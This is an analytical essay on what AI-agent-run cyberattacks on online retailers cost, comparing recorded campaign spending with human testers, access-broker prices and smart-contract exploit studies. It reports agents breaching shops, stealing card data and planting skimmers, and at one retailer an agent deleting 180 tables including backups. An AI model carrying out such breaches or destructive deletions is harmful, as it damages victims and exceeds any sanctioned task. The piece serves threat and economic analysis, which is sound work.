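The 101 scans cost $2,571 in total, well under half of even the recorded $7,005.71. The rest presumably paid for unfinished scans, scans outside the review, break-in attempts and Hermes.

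"Scan" probably refers to a run of Strix, the harness that looked for weaknesses. Between 23 and 31 August the operator ran Strix 146 times against 138 machines, for 633 hours in total. The average run took about four hours and twenty minutes, and about three ran at once. If the 101 scans took about as long, they cost nearly $6 an hour, compared with 18 to 65 cents an hour in the illustration for a successful October attack. The choice of model could explain much of the gap, since the hundred-step session in the earlier example costs five times as much on V4 Pro as on V4.1 Flash.

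### What the operator got

Between 10 and 15 September the operator launched 105 attack projects in Cairn and breached at least 27 companies, though Sela says the degree of access varied. The victims included a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline, an industrial supplies distributor and a fashion retailer. Successful breaches usually took the agents less than a day, and often only a few hours.

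The operator took at least 600,000 unexpired card records, all from two companies. US banks had issued 79% of the cards, according to Antipov. Some of the other 25 breaches gave the operator a way to collect cards later.

Accounts differ on how many victims had skimmers. The opening summary of Sela's report mentions five companies. Antipov and Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, both summarise Gambit's findings and say that skimmers were on 19 of the named victims' sites and more than 100 other websites. Counting those other websites makes a large difference to the cost per breach.

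The agents also did damage that the operator may not have intended. Hermes had an instruction to delete payment data from a shop's database after copying it. Antipov reports that at a bicycle retailer, an agent created temporary tables, then selected tables for deletion too broadly and removed 180, including backups made by the shop's administrators. The retailer's loss could be far greater than the few dollars of AI usage behind it.

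### Why $25 and $50 measure different things

The $25.46 is the average cost of a completed scan, whether or not anyone later got into the site, while Fagerland's $50 is per breach. Gambit's own wording makes the $25 easy to misread as a cost per breach. The title of Sela's report describes agents hacking retailers "for $25 a Company", and the page's short description says they "compromised online retailers for about $25 each".

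The October figure closest to Sela's $25 average is Radar Digital's average of $5 per project, which includes failures. By that comparison, the September operator paid about five times as much per target. Comparing $25 with $50 instead makes September look half as expensive. The $25 and $5 averages are not quite alike either, because a scan that only looks for weaknesses is a smaller job than a project that also tries to break in, and because Sela's average excludes unfinished scans while Radar Digital's includes projects that stopped early.

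The company counts are also easy to confuse. The headline of Knudsen (2026), *Brukte KI til å angripe 100 selskaper*, gives the number of companies attacked in the September campaign, which was 100. Of those, 27 were breached, compared with more than 100 in the October campaign.

The September operator succeeded against 27 companies in 105 projects, or about 26%, compared with roughly 8% to 10% in October. Scanning first may help explain the higher rate, but it was expensive. Cairn ran in September on the model that the October operator seems to have used, so a project may have cost $5 then too. If so, a scan and a project together would cost about $30 per target, and the operator would have to breach 60% of targets to get the cost down to $50 per breach.

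Running a $25 scan only to avoid $5 projects on hopeless sites would lose money. The scan makes sense if it finds ways in that Cairn would miss, or if the operator cares more about saving time than about the AI bill.

### What a breach cost in September

Dividing the total estimated spending by the 27 known breaches gives $444 to $667 per breach. If Gambit's estimates are right, this is an upper bound, because the spending covers about seven weeks but the 27 breaches cover only six days. The campaign had been running since July, and Sela says it affected at least tens of other companies.

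One rough way to correct the mismatch is to count only six days of spending. Sela's range works out to an average of $238 to $524 a day over the last three weeks, so six days would cost about $1,430 to $3,140. The other is to keep the full spending and add the hundred or so other websites with skimmers to the 27 companies.

| Spending counted | Breaches counted | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks, $12,000 to $18,000 | 27 companies | $444 to $667 |
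| Seven weeks, $12,000 to $18,000 | 27 companies and 100 other sites | $94 to $142 |
| Six days, about $1,430 to $3,140 | 27 companies | $53 to $116 |

Neither correction is reliable on its own. The six-day figure leaves out earlier scans that may have led to the September breaches. The count of 127 mixes companies with websites, and one company may own several infected sites. The operator also may not have breached all of them during the seven weeks of spending. Still, both results are far below $444, and a cost of around $100 per breach seems more likely than $500.

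That would be about twice Fagerland's $50. But the October figure could plausibly be anywhere from $19 to $133, so the evidence is too weak to show which campaign spent less per breach.

OpenRouter's daily charges for the last three weeks, split by model, would do the most to narrow the September range. They would replace the extrapolated part of the bill and show how much the operator spent on scanning, break-ins and Hermes. Dates for the earlier breaches and the skimmer infections would also help narrow it by showing which ones the known spending paid for.

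Gambit could analyse only 48 of the 105 Cairn projects because the other 57 had been deleted from the server. If all 27 breaches came from the surviving 48 and the deleted projects succeeded equally often, there would have been about 59 breaches in total, and the cost per breach would fall by more than half. If the operator mostly deleted failed projects, 27 could be close to the full count for those six days.

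### Whether the same operator ran both campaigns

In both the September and October campaigns, someone wrote instructions in Chinese and used Cairn against online shops. Names on the October panels suggest that campaign also used OpenRouter and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the September operator did. These similarities are weak evidence of a single operator, as in the November Cairn case.

The September operator stole cards and planted skimmers, whereas the October operator seemed to want lasting access first. September's attacks used Strix and Hermes alongside Cairn. October's may also have used other harnesses, which NorForge could easily have missed because it was watching Cairn panels.

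Neither firm's account establishes a link. Snorre Fagerland cites Gambit's report as the lead for his search, and Sela's report came out too early to address the question. According to Constantin, Gambit does not tie the campaign it reported to any named group or country. Knudsen writes that the hacker is reportedly based in China, but instructions in Chinese are weak evidence of where the operator was.

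Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of Satter's Reuters story, also treats Gambit's campaign as a separate case. It reports 25 breached companies in that campaign, compared with Gambit's 27.

On 25 September, the day the October campaign began, InternetUA reported that Gambit's attacker was still setting up new servers after efforts to shut down the old ones, citing the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The timing is consistent with either the same person moving on to new targets or a second operator starting while the first was still active.

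A later case shows how little the choice of tools proves. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes another exposed server, from which an operator used Strix and Cairn to breach three payment processors and steal 737,793 cards. In its tools and its interest in card data, that operation resembles September's more closely than the October campaign does. Yet ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) says that SOCRadar has not attributed it to a known group. (The $3 in that title is again a cost per target, for an operation that scanned 26 payment and affiliate companies.)

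If different operators ran the two campaigns, their spending is evidence from two separate businesses that AI-run attacks on shops are cheap. If one operator ran both, the figures come from a single business that may have changed its methods between September and October, perhaps by dropping the expensive scans.

Gambit and NorForge may already hold enough data to settle whether the two campaigns are linked. They could compare account keys, server addresses, target lists and the exact wording of instructions. One open panel gave full access to an attacker's store of stolen data. A match between such a store and Gambit's staging server would be much stronger evidence than a shared language or harness.

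## What the same work costs when people do it

Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, earn about $60 an hour in the United States. At that wage, the $50 that each breach cost in October would pay for 50 minutes of a tester's time. Each breach took about twelve attempts, so the tester would have roughly four minutes per website. That is too little time to search an online shop properly, so the agents were almost certainly cheaper than a professional for this kind of bulk attack.

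How much agents save depends on how long a person would need for the same work. If people had the same success rate as the agents, a breach would cost $720 in wages at one hour per site and $5,760 at a full working day per site. The best evidence comparing agents with people comes from tests that put both on the same network.

### Agents against professional testers

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents search for security flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which included about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional a flat $2,000 for up to ten hours of active work. They awarded points for each flaw based on how difficult it was to find and use and how serious it was. The $60 hourly wage also comes from this paper and corresponds to an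 average salary of $125,034 a year.

The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module that checks their findings. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS and scored the first ten hours of each.

| | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | Ten professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $18.21 | $59 | about $60 |
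| Valid findings | 6 of 11 submitted | 9 of 11 submitted | 3 to 13 each |
| Professionals outscored | 5 | 9 | |
| Cost per valid finding | $30 | $66 | $87 on average |

The last row is calculated as if each professional worked the full ten hours at $60 an hour. On that basis, a finding cost between a quarter and two-thirds less with the agents than with the professionals. The top-scoring professional found 13 valid flaws at $46 each, less than with the more expensive version of ARTEMIS, but that person had also scouted the network beforehand.

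The version of ARTEMIS that beat nine of ten testers cost $59 an hour, almost exactly a tester's wage. People often quote the study's result with another version's lower price. AppSec Santa's *AI pentesting agents 2026*, for example, credits ARTEMIS with beating nine of ten testers at $18 an hour.

The saving looks larger when measured against what the researchers paid the human testers. At $2,000 per person, a valid finding cost $290, or four to ten times as much as one from ARTEMIS. This may be the fairer figure for a customer, because a company that hires a tester for a short job will usually pay more than the hourly equivalent of a salary. It is less relevant to a criminal, who earns whatever the attack brings in.

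Some of the flaws were minor, so not every finding amounts to a breach. But every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system, so ten hours of work, or $600 in wages, was enough for each of them to breach at least one machine. Their task was easier than breaking into one particular shop, because they started with a student account and could choose from thousands of machines.

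The university's staff also knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. This probably helped both sides, but it makes the results a poor guide to attacks on a company that is trying to stop them.

ARTEMIS submitted more false findings than the professionals did. In one case it reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. Similar mistakes could have inflated October's breach count. ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical controls and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it got into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page.

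Agents have improved since then. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people for the research organisation RAND. It concludes that by April 2026 AI had made hacking skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In RAND's previous study, AI assistance brought no statistically significant improvement.

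The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested newer models on realistic simulations of a company network. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both consistently took full control, in attacks that the institute estimates would take human experts several working days. At $60 an hour, five eight-hour days of that work would cost $2,400.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) puts the cost of a complete attack by an AI agent, PentestGPT V2, on a five-machine practice network at about $28.50. The agent took over four of the machines. A human tester would have to do the same in under half an hour to match that price. The $2,400 and $28.50 figures come from different networks, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful saving.

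### Why some studies find far larger savings

The cost difference is much larger on practice puzzles. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares $109 in AI charges with $17,218 of human labour on a set of security puzzles. The agent's own developers made the comparison, valuing human time at $48.54 an hour, which implies about 355 hours of work.

The security companies Wiz and Irregular report an even wider gap. They built ten lab challenges modelled on valuable flaws in real systems and gave them to agents running on three leading 2025 models. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap* (2026) says the agents completed such challenges for under $50 in AI charges, compared with close to $100,000 for human researchers. SC Media reports most challenges cost less than $1 per success, and those needing several runs cost $1 to $10.

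The $100,000 is harder to believe than the AI figures. If it covers all ten challenges, then at $60 an hour it would pay for about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, on each, which seems very long for a lab exercise. The sum may instead reflect the cost of finding comparable flaws in real companies, where nobody knows in advance whether any exist.

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, reports that the agents were generally very good at directed tasks and less effective with less direction. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes a sharp decline in performance when agents had to select targets and set priorities themselves. The October agents avoided part of this problem because their tasks already named shops that a program had screened.

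Failed attempts also distort the comparison. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) separates the cost of successful and failed runs on a set of security tasks. With GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, a success cost 15 cents on average and a failure about 50 cents. The overall average of 27 cents implies that about two-thirds of the runs succeeded, so total spending, including failures, was about 40 cents per success. With the newer GPT-5.5, a failure cost eight times as much as a success. In the October campaign, successes probably cost more than failures because they ran for so long.

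In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues made an early estimate of what it cost to exploit publicly known flaws with agents. AppSec Santa reports that GPT-4 succeeded on 87% of such flaws when given a published description, but on only 13% in a benchmark of real ones. Those results are mainly of historical interest because agents can now find flaws themselves. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* describes how the security company Searchlight Cyber gave a model the source code of WordPress, the software behind many websites. For about $25, the model found a flaw and worked out how to use it to take full control of a site.

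### What criminals charge for access

A criminal can buy access to a company from an initial access broker, who breaks into systems and sells the access. According to Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026), the average price fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 by early 2026. The figures appear in a report by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. SANS, a security training organisation, cites the same report for an average of about $671 in 2025.

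These prices can be far from what the break-ins cost. The broker has to cover time, risk and access that nobody buys, and wants a profit. Brokers also set prices by what they think the buyer can earn. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* notes that they use a victim's revenue to justify the asking price. A price can be high even when the break-in cost almost nothing, for example if the broker found a working password in a large batch of stolen ones.

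Competition should bring the brokers' price closer to the cost of using AI. If many people can get for $50 what brokers sell for $439, some will undercut the brokers, and the price will keep falling until it barely covers the AI bill, the seller's time and the risk. That will happen only if $50 breaches are common and as useful to buyers as what brokers already sell.

Breaches like these could quickly become common. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) counted 530 threads offering access to companies for sale on five criminal forums in the second half of 2025. The October operator breached about 100 companies in three weeks, a pace that would reach nearly 870 in six months. Some threads may offer access to several companies, and many sales happen elsewhere, but a few such operators could still add a lot to the supply.

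It is much more doubtful that the October breaches match the quality of the access sold on these forums. Where the sellers specified a level of access, 43% offered an ordinary user's account on a company's internal network and 32% an administrator's. An October breach might give the attacker a shop's payment system or only a product support site. Cheap website breaches should therefore push down the price of website access first, and may hardly affect the price of an administrator's account.

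Whether prices have already moved depends on whose figures one uses. The fall to $439 is a 69% drop, which Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* attributes to an oversupply of automated tools. AI agents are probably not the main cause, because more than three-quarters of the drop had happened by 2025, when the price averaged $671, before the release of the models that seem to have powered the October campaign. Darkweb IQ, the company behind the price figures, gives a different explanation in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, describing a glut of cheap access that is of limited use to buyers.

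In Rapid7's data, by contrast, the average asking price rose from $2,726 in the second half of 2024 to $113,275 a year later. Most of that rise comes from DarkForums, a forum Rapid7 had not included before. On RAMP, which had almost as many threads, the average was about $6,400. If every thread counted equally, the DarkForums average must have been around $260,000, which suggests that a few extreme demands distorted it. Among the forums in both years' data, prices rose sixfold on Exploit and halved on BreachForums.

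SOCRadar's *2026 Dark Web Price Index* also reports rising prices for corporate access, as brokers turn to larger companies. Darkweb IQ's average could still fall if the market is splitting, with limited access plentiful and cheap while more powerful access is scarce and expensive. However, Rapid7 and SOCRadar both sell security services, and asking prices show only what sellers hoped to get.

None of the dated averages is recent enough to show an effect of the October campaign. The most useful evidence would be actual sale prices for access to mid-sized online shops before and after autumn 2026. If those prices stay near $400 while AI-run breaches multiply, the breaches are probably worth less to buyers than the access that brokers usually sell.

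### A Chrome exploit for $40,000

Some targets remain expensive to attack even with the best agents. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to attack Google's Chrome browser. XBOW built a full chain of exploits, which are working methods of using flaws. The chain used three previously unknown flaws to get from an ordinary web page through Chrome's protective barriers to the computer itself. The work ran from 2 to 7 August 2026 and cost about $40,000 in AI charges, a figure XBOW reconstructed from its usage logs.

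Google paid XBOW $250,000 for the chain and has fixed the flaws. Google sets the reward, so it is neither the cost of the work nor a market price. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company quadrupled its base rates for one class of Chrome flaw in October, though those flaws had not become harder to find.

The agents searched Chrome's code, tested ideas and built parts of the exploit. People chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which parts to combine. XBOW also paid for backup parts. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the team had to replace one of the original flaws with a backup because Google already knew about it.

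Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months for such a chain. That is two to three years of work for one person, which would cost $250,000 to $375,000 at the average tester's salary. People who can break into Chrome probably earn more, which would make the saving larger.

But the $40,000 excludes the cost of XBOW's earlier work. The company set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. If that work had used AI at the August rate of nearly $6,700 a day, sixty days would have cost $400,000 and eliminated the saving. The earlier work was probably less intensive, but nobody outside XBOW can calculate what the first successful chain cost without seeing the bill.

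The $40,000 would pay for 800 breaches at October's average of $50. A Chrome exploit could still be worth the price to an attacker, because it can work against many computers until their owners install the fix, whereas a breach gives access to one company. An exploit used successfully 800 times would also cost $50 per victim. But the attacker has to spend the $40,000 before the first success, and may end up with nothing.

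Out-of-date software is much cheaper to attack. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes an attack on the chat program Discord, which contained an old version of Chrome's underlying software. The attack cost about $2,283 in AI charges and some 20 hours of a researcher's time, worth another $1,200 at a tester's wage.

The cost also depends on how much of the job a figure covers. Xint's $4 in September was for finding a single flaw in one part of Chrome, while XBOW had to find several and make them work together. Popular software can also be cheap to attack, as the $25 WordPress flaw shows. A flaw like that could let attackers into many websites at once and bring the cost per breach far below $50 until the sites' owners updated the software.

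Even hard targets may soon cost less to breach. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model built five working exploit chains against Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux in lab tests.

### Which ratios hold up

In each row, the ratio is the human cost or market price divided by the AI bill.

| Comparison | Ratio | Main weakness |
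|---|---|---|
| Testers' wages and ARTEMIS, per valid finding | 1.3 to 2.9 | One network and 2025 models |
| Estimated wages and AI charges for a Chrome chain | 6 to 9 | Leaves out XBOW's earlier work |
| Average access price and October's cost per breach | about 9 | A price, probably for better access |
| Labour and AI charges on security puzzles | about 160 | The developers' own figures |
| Labour and AI charges in the Wiz and Irregular study | about 2,000 | Lab challenges and an unexplained human cost |

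The ARTEMIS and Chrome results suggest that skilled work costs between one and ten times as much when people do it as when agents do. The difference is probably greater for bulk attacks on online shops, because the agents seem to have used a much cheaper model than ARTEMIS did. Even at one hour per site, a professional tester would cost about 14 times as much as the agents, and at half a day per site, about 58 times as much.

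A ratio of 2,000 would require a person to spend $100,000 per breach, or about 139 hours on each of twelve shops. No sensible attacker would spend more than three weeks on one shop before moving on. A ratio of 160 is less absurd but would still require about eleven hours per shop.

Real attackers may also value their time at much less than $60 an hour. At $10 an hour, one breach for every twelve sites, with an hour spent on each, costs $120. That is only 2.4 times the $50 per breach in the October campaign, and the $50 leaves out the operator's time. A fair test would give professionals and agents the same few hundred shops, with the owners' permission, and divide each side's full costs by the number of shops it breached.

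## Costs the estimate leaves out, and whether a breach pays

The $50 covers only AI usage. The October operator also needed servers, AI accounts, a working harness and a list of suitable shops, and had to spend some time on all of it. They then had to turn the access into money and avoid arrest.

### What the other items might cost

The published accounts don't put a price on any of these, so the following figures are guesses, useful only for their rough size.

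Somebody had to check more shops than ended up on the list. Placing test orders with a program is cheap, so even if only one site in ten passed, checking 12,000 sites at a cent each would have cost $120. The traffic figures may have cost more if they came from a paid service. The campaign's 14 control panels would add $280 a month if each ran on its own $20-a-month server.

Cairn is free, but installing and adapting a harness takes work. In Gambit's September case, Sela found that Hermes had 121 "skills", or written instructions for particular jobs, 78 of them for attacks. Hermes can write skills itself, so the number doesn't show how long the operator spent on them. Forty hours of set-up at $30 an hour would cost $1,200.

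There is no record of how many hours the October operator worked. The September operator typed 1,951 prompts. Assuming each took two minutes, that is about 65 hours of work, or $1,950 at $30 an hour. The labor would cost about $490 at 30 seconds per prompt and about $4,900 at five minutes. The October operator may have typed much less, because the instructions were short and tasks were fed to the agents automatically, but somebody still had to read what the agents found.

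The expected cost of arrest is its probability times the amount the operator would pay to avoid it. If that amount is $200,000 and the chance of arrest is 1%, the risk adds $2,000 to the cost of the campaign. An operator who expects police to ignore attacks on foreign shops would put the expected cost near zero.

| Item | Assumption | Total | Per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI usage | Fagerland's estimate | $5,000 | $50 |
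| Finding and checking shops | 12,000 sites at one cent | $120 | $1.20 |
| Servers | 14 at $20 for a month | $280 | $2.80 |
| Setting up the harness | 40 hours at $30 | $1,200 | $12 |
| Operator's time | 65 hours at $30 | $1,950 | $19.50 |
| Lost accounts | Five, each with $50 of credit | $250 | $2.50 |
| Risk of arrest | 1% chance of a $200,000 loss | $2,000 | $20 |
| Total before turning access into money | | $10,800 | $108 |

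On these guesses, the omitted items cost slightly more than the AI did. A second campaign would be cheaper because the harness would already work. If AI prices fell by nine-tenths, the AI cost per breach would fall from $50 to $5, but the total would fall only from $108 to $63.

### The break-even rule

Let c be the cost per attempt, p the success rate, V the value of a breached target and m the cost of turning one breach into money. Each attempt costs c and has a probability p of bringing in V − m. It pays on average if p × (V − m) is greater than c, which is the same as:

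V > c ÷ p + m

The right-hand side is the break-even value. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley gives a general version for attackers who want money: the average gain must exceed the cost. He insists that the cost include finding victims and cashing in, and that the average cover failed attacks as well as successful ones.

At October's $4.17 per attempt and a success rate of one in twelve, a breach must be worth $50 to break even, excluding the cost of monetising it. Lin and colleagues paid each professional in their university test a flat fee of $2,000. If a person attacked each site for that fee with the same success rate, a breach would have to be worth $24,000, and attacking all 1,200 sites would cost $2.4 million.

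The size of that drop depends heavily on the $2,000 figure. With the cheap labour of the earlier example, at $10 an hour and one hour per site, the break-even value falls only from $120 to $50. Few people could keep that up for 1,200 sites, but the comparison with professional labour is the one that favours AI most.

AI agents can make small shops profitable to breach, because many are worth more to a criminal than the $50 AI bill per site but far less than $24,000 in labour. If each breached shop is worth $500, a hundred breaches would bring in $50,000, leaving $45,000 after the AI bill, or about $39,000 after all the costs in the table. With $24,000 of labour per site, the same hundred breaches would lose $2.35 million. If stolen cards sell for $5 each, ten cards from one shop would cover the $50 AI bill, but it would take 4,800 to cover the labour.

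The cost of turning a breach into money changes this picture a great deal, because cheaper break-ins do nothing to reduce it:

| Cost of turning one breach into money | Break-even value at $2,000 an attempt | Break-even value at $4.17 an attempt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $24,000 | $50 | 480 |
| $500 | $24,500 | $550 | 45 |
| $5,000 | $29,000 | $5,050 | 6 |

If cashing in costs $5,000 per victim, most small shops remain safe from a rational criminal however cheap the agents are.

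An attacker can reduce this problem by checking what each breach is worth before spending more on it. Say 90 of the hundred breaches are worthless, ten are worth $2,000 each, and cashing in on a breach costs $500. After the AI bill, cashing in on all hundred would lose $35,000, while cashing in on only the ten valuable ones would make $10,000. So a campaign can be profitable even if the average breach is worth little, as long as the attacker can cheaply tell which ones are worth pursuing.

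### Why effort per victim used to protect small targets

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) explains why few internet users come to harm in any given year, even though most neglect basic precautions. The explanation rests on how an attacker's costs grow with the number of victims. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, as with a mass email. It is non-scalable if each victim takes separate effort, so the cost rises in proportion to the number attacked.

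An attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people and has to earn more from each. Wealth and fame are concentrated among a few people, so such an attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone. The rest are safe from this kind of attack, even with weak passwords, because they aren't worth the effort.

Dinei Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. A method can therefore work in every demonstration and still lose money for a criminal who relies on it.

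The attacker also has to find the right victims. Herley calls a target viable if an attack on it would succeed and earn more than it costs. If one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attacks, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among viable targets as among the others. Such signs are rare, and an attacker who insists on them will also pass over most of the viable targets.

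Suppose a share d of targets is viable and, to break even, an attacker needs a share T of attacks to succeed. The sign used to choose targets must then be at least T/d times as common among viable targets as among all targets. T falls as the cost of an attempt falls. If one site in 1,000 is viable and each success brings $10,000, an attacker spending $2,000 per attempt needs one attack in five to succeed, so the sign must be 200 times as common among viable sites as among all sites. At $4.17 per attempt, one success in about 2,400 is enough, and an attacker who chose sites at random would average about one in 1,000.

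By Herley's definition, though, the October attacks were still non-scalable. The agents worked on each site separately, so attacking 2,400 sites would have cost about twice as much as attacking 1,200. But the cost per victim had fallen low enough for an attacker to pay it more than a thousand times.

This may even give the attacker an advantage that mass attacks lack. Herley points out that a scalable attack is very visible because millions of people receive the same thing, which alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals. Sela reports that in the September campaign the agents chose each route as they went, and their methods mostly differed from one victim to the next. So a defender who studies one of those break-ins learns less about the next.

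Herley also suggests creating decoys that look like viable targets and waste the attacker's effort. If half the sites on a list like October's were decoys that cost as much to attack as real shops, the cost per breach would double to $100. That would have been a serious obstacle at $2,000 an attempt, but at $4.17 it would take a very large number of decoys to make an operator give up.

### The argument that language models change this

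Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, predicted much of this more than a year before the October campaign. Attackers have always had to choose between putting great effort into one rich victim and using one generic method against millions. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models allow both at once.

They model an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to use it. Software with 10,000 users is easier to attack than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers used to concentrate on popular products. A shop that runs its own custom software is the extreme case, because it is the only possible victim. It becomes worth attacking only when finding its flaw costs less than the attacker can make from that one shop.

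Carlini and colleagues also explain why an unreliable model can still be useful to criminals. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reports a flaw that isn't there, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. A legitimate business could rarely tolerate such errors. In October more than 90% of attempts failed, counting failures of every kind, and the operator still had a hundred recorded breaches.

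Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled people has protected ordinary targets for over a decade, and that agents can now probe thousands of systems at almost no extra cost, so that low success rates "remain economically viable". The October campaign supports the claim about skills better than the claim about cost. Failed attempts probably accounted for most of the $50. At a success rate of 0.1%, $4.17 per attempt would become $4,170 per breach, and many small shops would again be too expensive to attack.

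Both papers use demonstrations and benchmark results to argue about what attackers could afford. The October campaign is good evidence for their claims about cost, but it can't confirm the rest of their arguments because nobody has published what the operator earned.

### Smart contracts, where researchers could count the money

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the funds directly, so researchers can copy the blockchain, run an attack on the copy and see how much it would have brought in.

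Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in late 2025 in a research programme at Anthropic. They began with 9.4 million contracts and applied simple filters, much as the October operator screened shops. The last filter kept only contracts whose tokens had at least $1,000 available for trading. That left 2,849 contracts, none of which had a known flaw. They then ran a GPT-5 agent once on each.

| Result for the GPT-5 agent | Amount |
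|---|---|
| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
| Total cost of 2,849 runs | $3,476 |
| Contracts with a profitable flaw | 2 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average simulated revenue per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average net profit per flaw | $109 |

This case supplies figures for both sides of the break-even rule. The agent succeeded on about 0.07% of contracts, and dividing $1.22 by that rate gives the $1,738. Turning a breach into money cost practically nothing because the contract paid out in cryptocurrency, but the margin was still only 6%.

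The total profit of $218 doesn't account for the researchers' time. At $30 an hour, it would pay for about seven hours of work, much less than it must have taken to build the agent and choose the contracts. The profit also depends on two successes, one worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200. If scans of similar contracts found two flaws on average, about 40% of them would find one or none by chance, and most of those would lose money.

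The return also depended on timing. The more valuable flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when more money backed the contract's tokens. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A criminal running the same scan would have been competing with such attackers.

Most of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, and most of the October bill was probably spent on targets where the agents found nothing. Xiao and colleagues expected better filters and better models to reduce this waste. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70%. If the whole bill fell by as much, the profit per flaw would rise from $109 to about $1,330. But the bill may fall by less, because they measured the 70% drop on successful attacks, and an agent can use many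 tokens on a contract that has no flaw.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, calculated how much a flaw must be worth for scanning to break even. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, an attacker who scans them all needs about $6,000 per flaw, which implies a cost of about $6 per scan. A defender doing the same scans needs $60,000. The tenfold gap would make sense if defenders receive a reward of about a tenth of the money they protect, while attackers keep everything they steal.

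Later figures from *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) look far more lucrative, but the agents were tested on contracts that real attackers had already robbed, and were told which function contained the flaw. The best agent took $57.4 million in simulation from 200 contracts, at $2.39 per contract, or about $478 in total. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at 37 cents per contract, nearly four-fifths of the money for less than a sixth of the cost. These costs leave out the search for vulnerable contracts, which was nearly the entire expense in Xiao and colleagues' scan. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheaply a model can use a known flaw than of profit.

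*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, March 2026) tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but no agent managed a profitable attack in 110 attempts. The agents had no hints and had to obtain the tokens needed for the attack themselves.

Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had successfully attacked all 12 recent cases in an updated version of Xiao and colleagues' benchmark. Its simulated revenue was $35 million. The model had up to eight tries at each contract, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but the earlier failure is clearly weak evidence of what strong models can do now. The paper gives no costs, and again all the contracts had known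 victims.

These studies suggest that an agent can make money where a breach pays out immediately, though the one scan of contracts without known flaws barely made a profit. Breaching an online shop makes money less directly, because the attacker has to find a buyer, either for the access or for card details collected from the shop.

### What the October operator earned

Nobody outside the operation knows whether the October campaign made any money. Snorre Fagerland saw the agents gain access for later use, but reports no profit from it. In the attack on a US retailer graphed in his report, the Cairn harness marked the goal as met once the agent had planted a tool for getting back in, before anyone had made money from the access.

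The access may have lost much of its value because NorForge and Reuters warned the affected companies. An operator who was waiting to profit from it may have waited too long. If so, the campaign lost money even at $50 per breach.

If the operator could sell access at the brokers' average of $439, about 12 sales out of a hundred would cover the AI bill, and about 25 would cover the full $10,800 in the first table. But many of these breaches were probably worth less than what brokers usually sell. At $100 each, the operator would need 50 sales to cover the AI bill, and selling all hundred would not cover the full cost.

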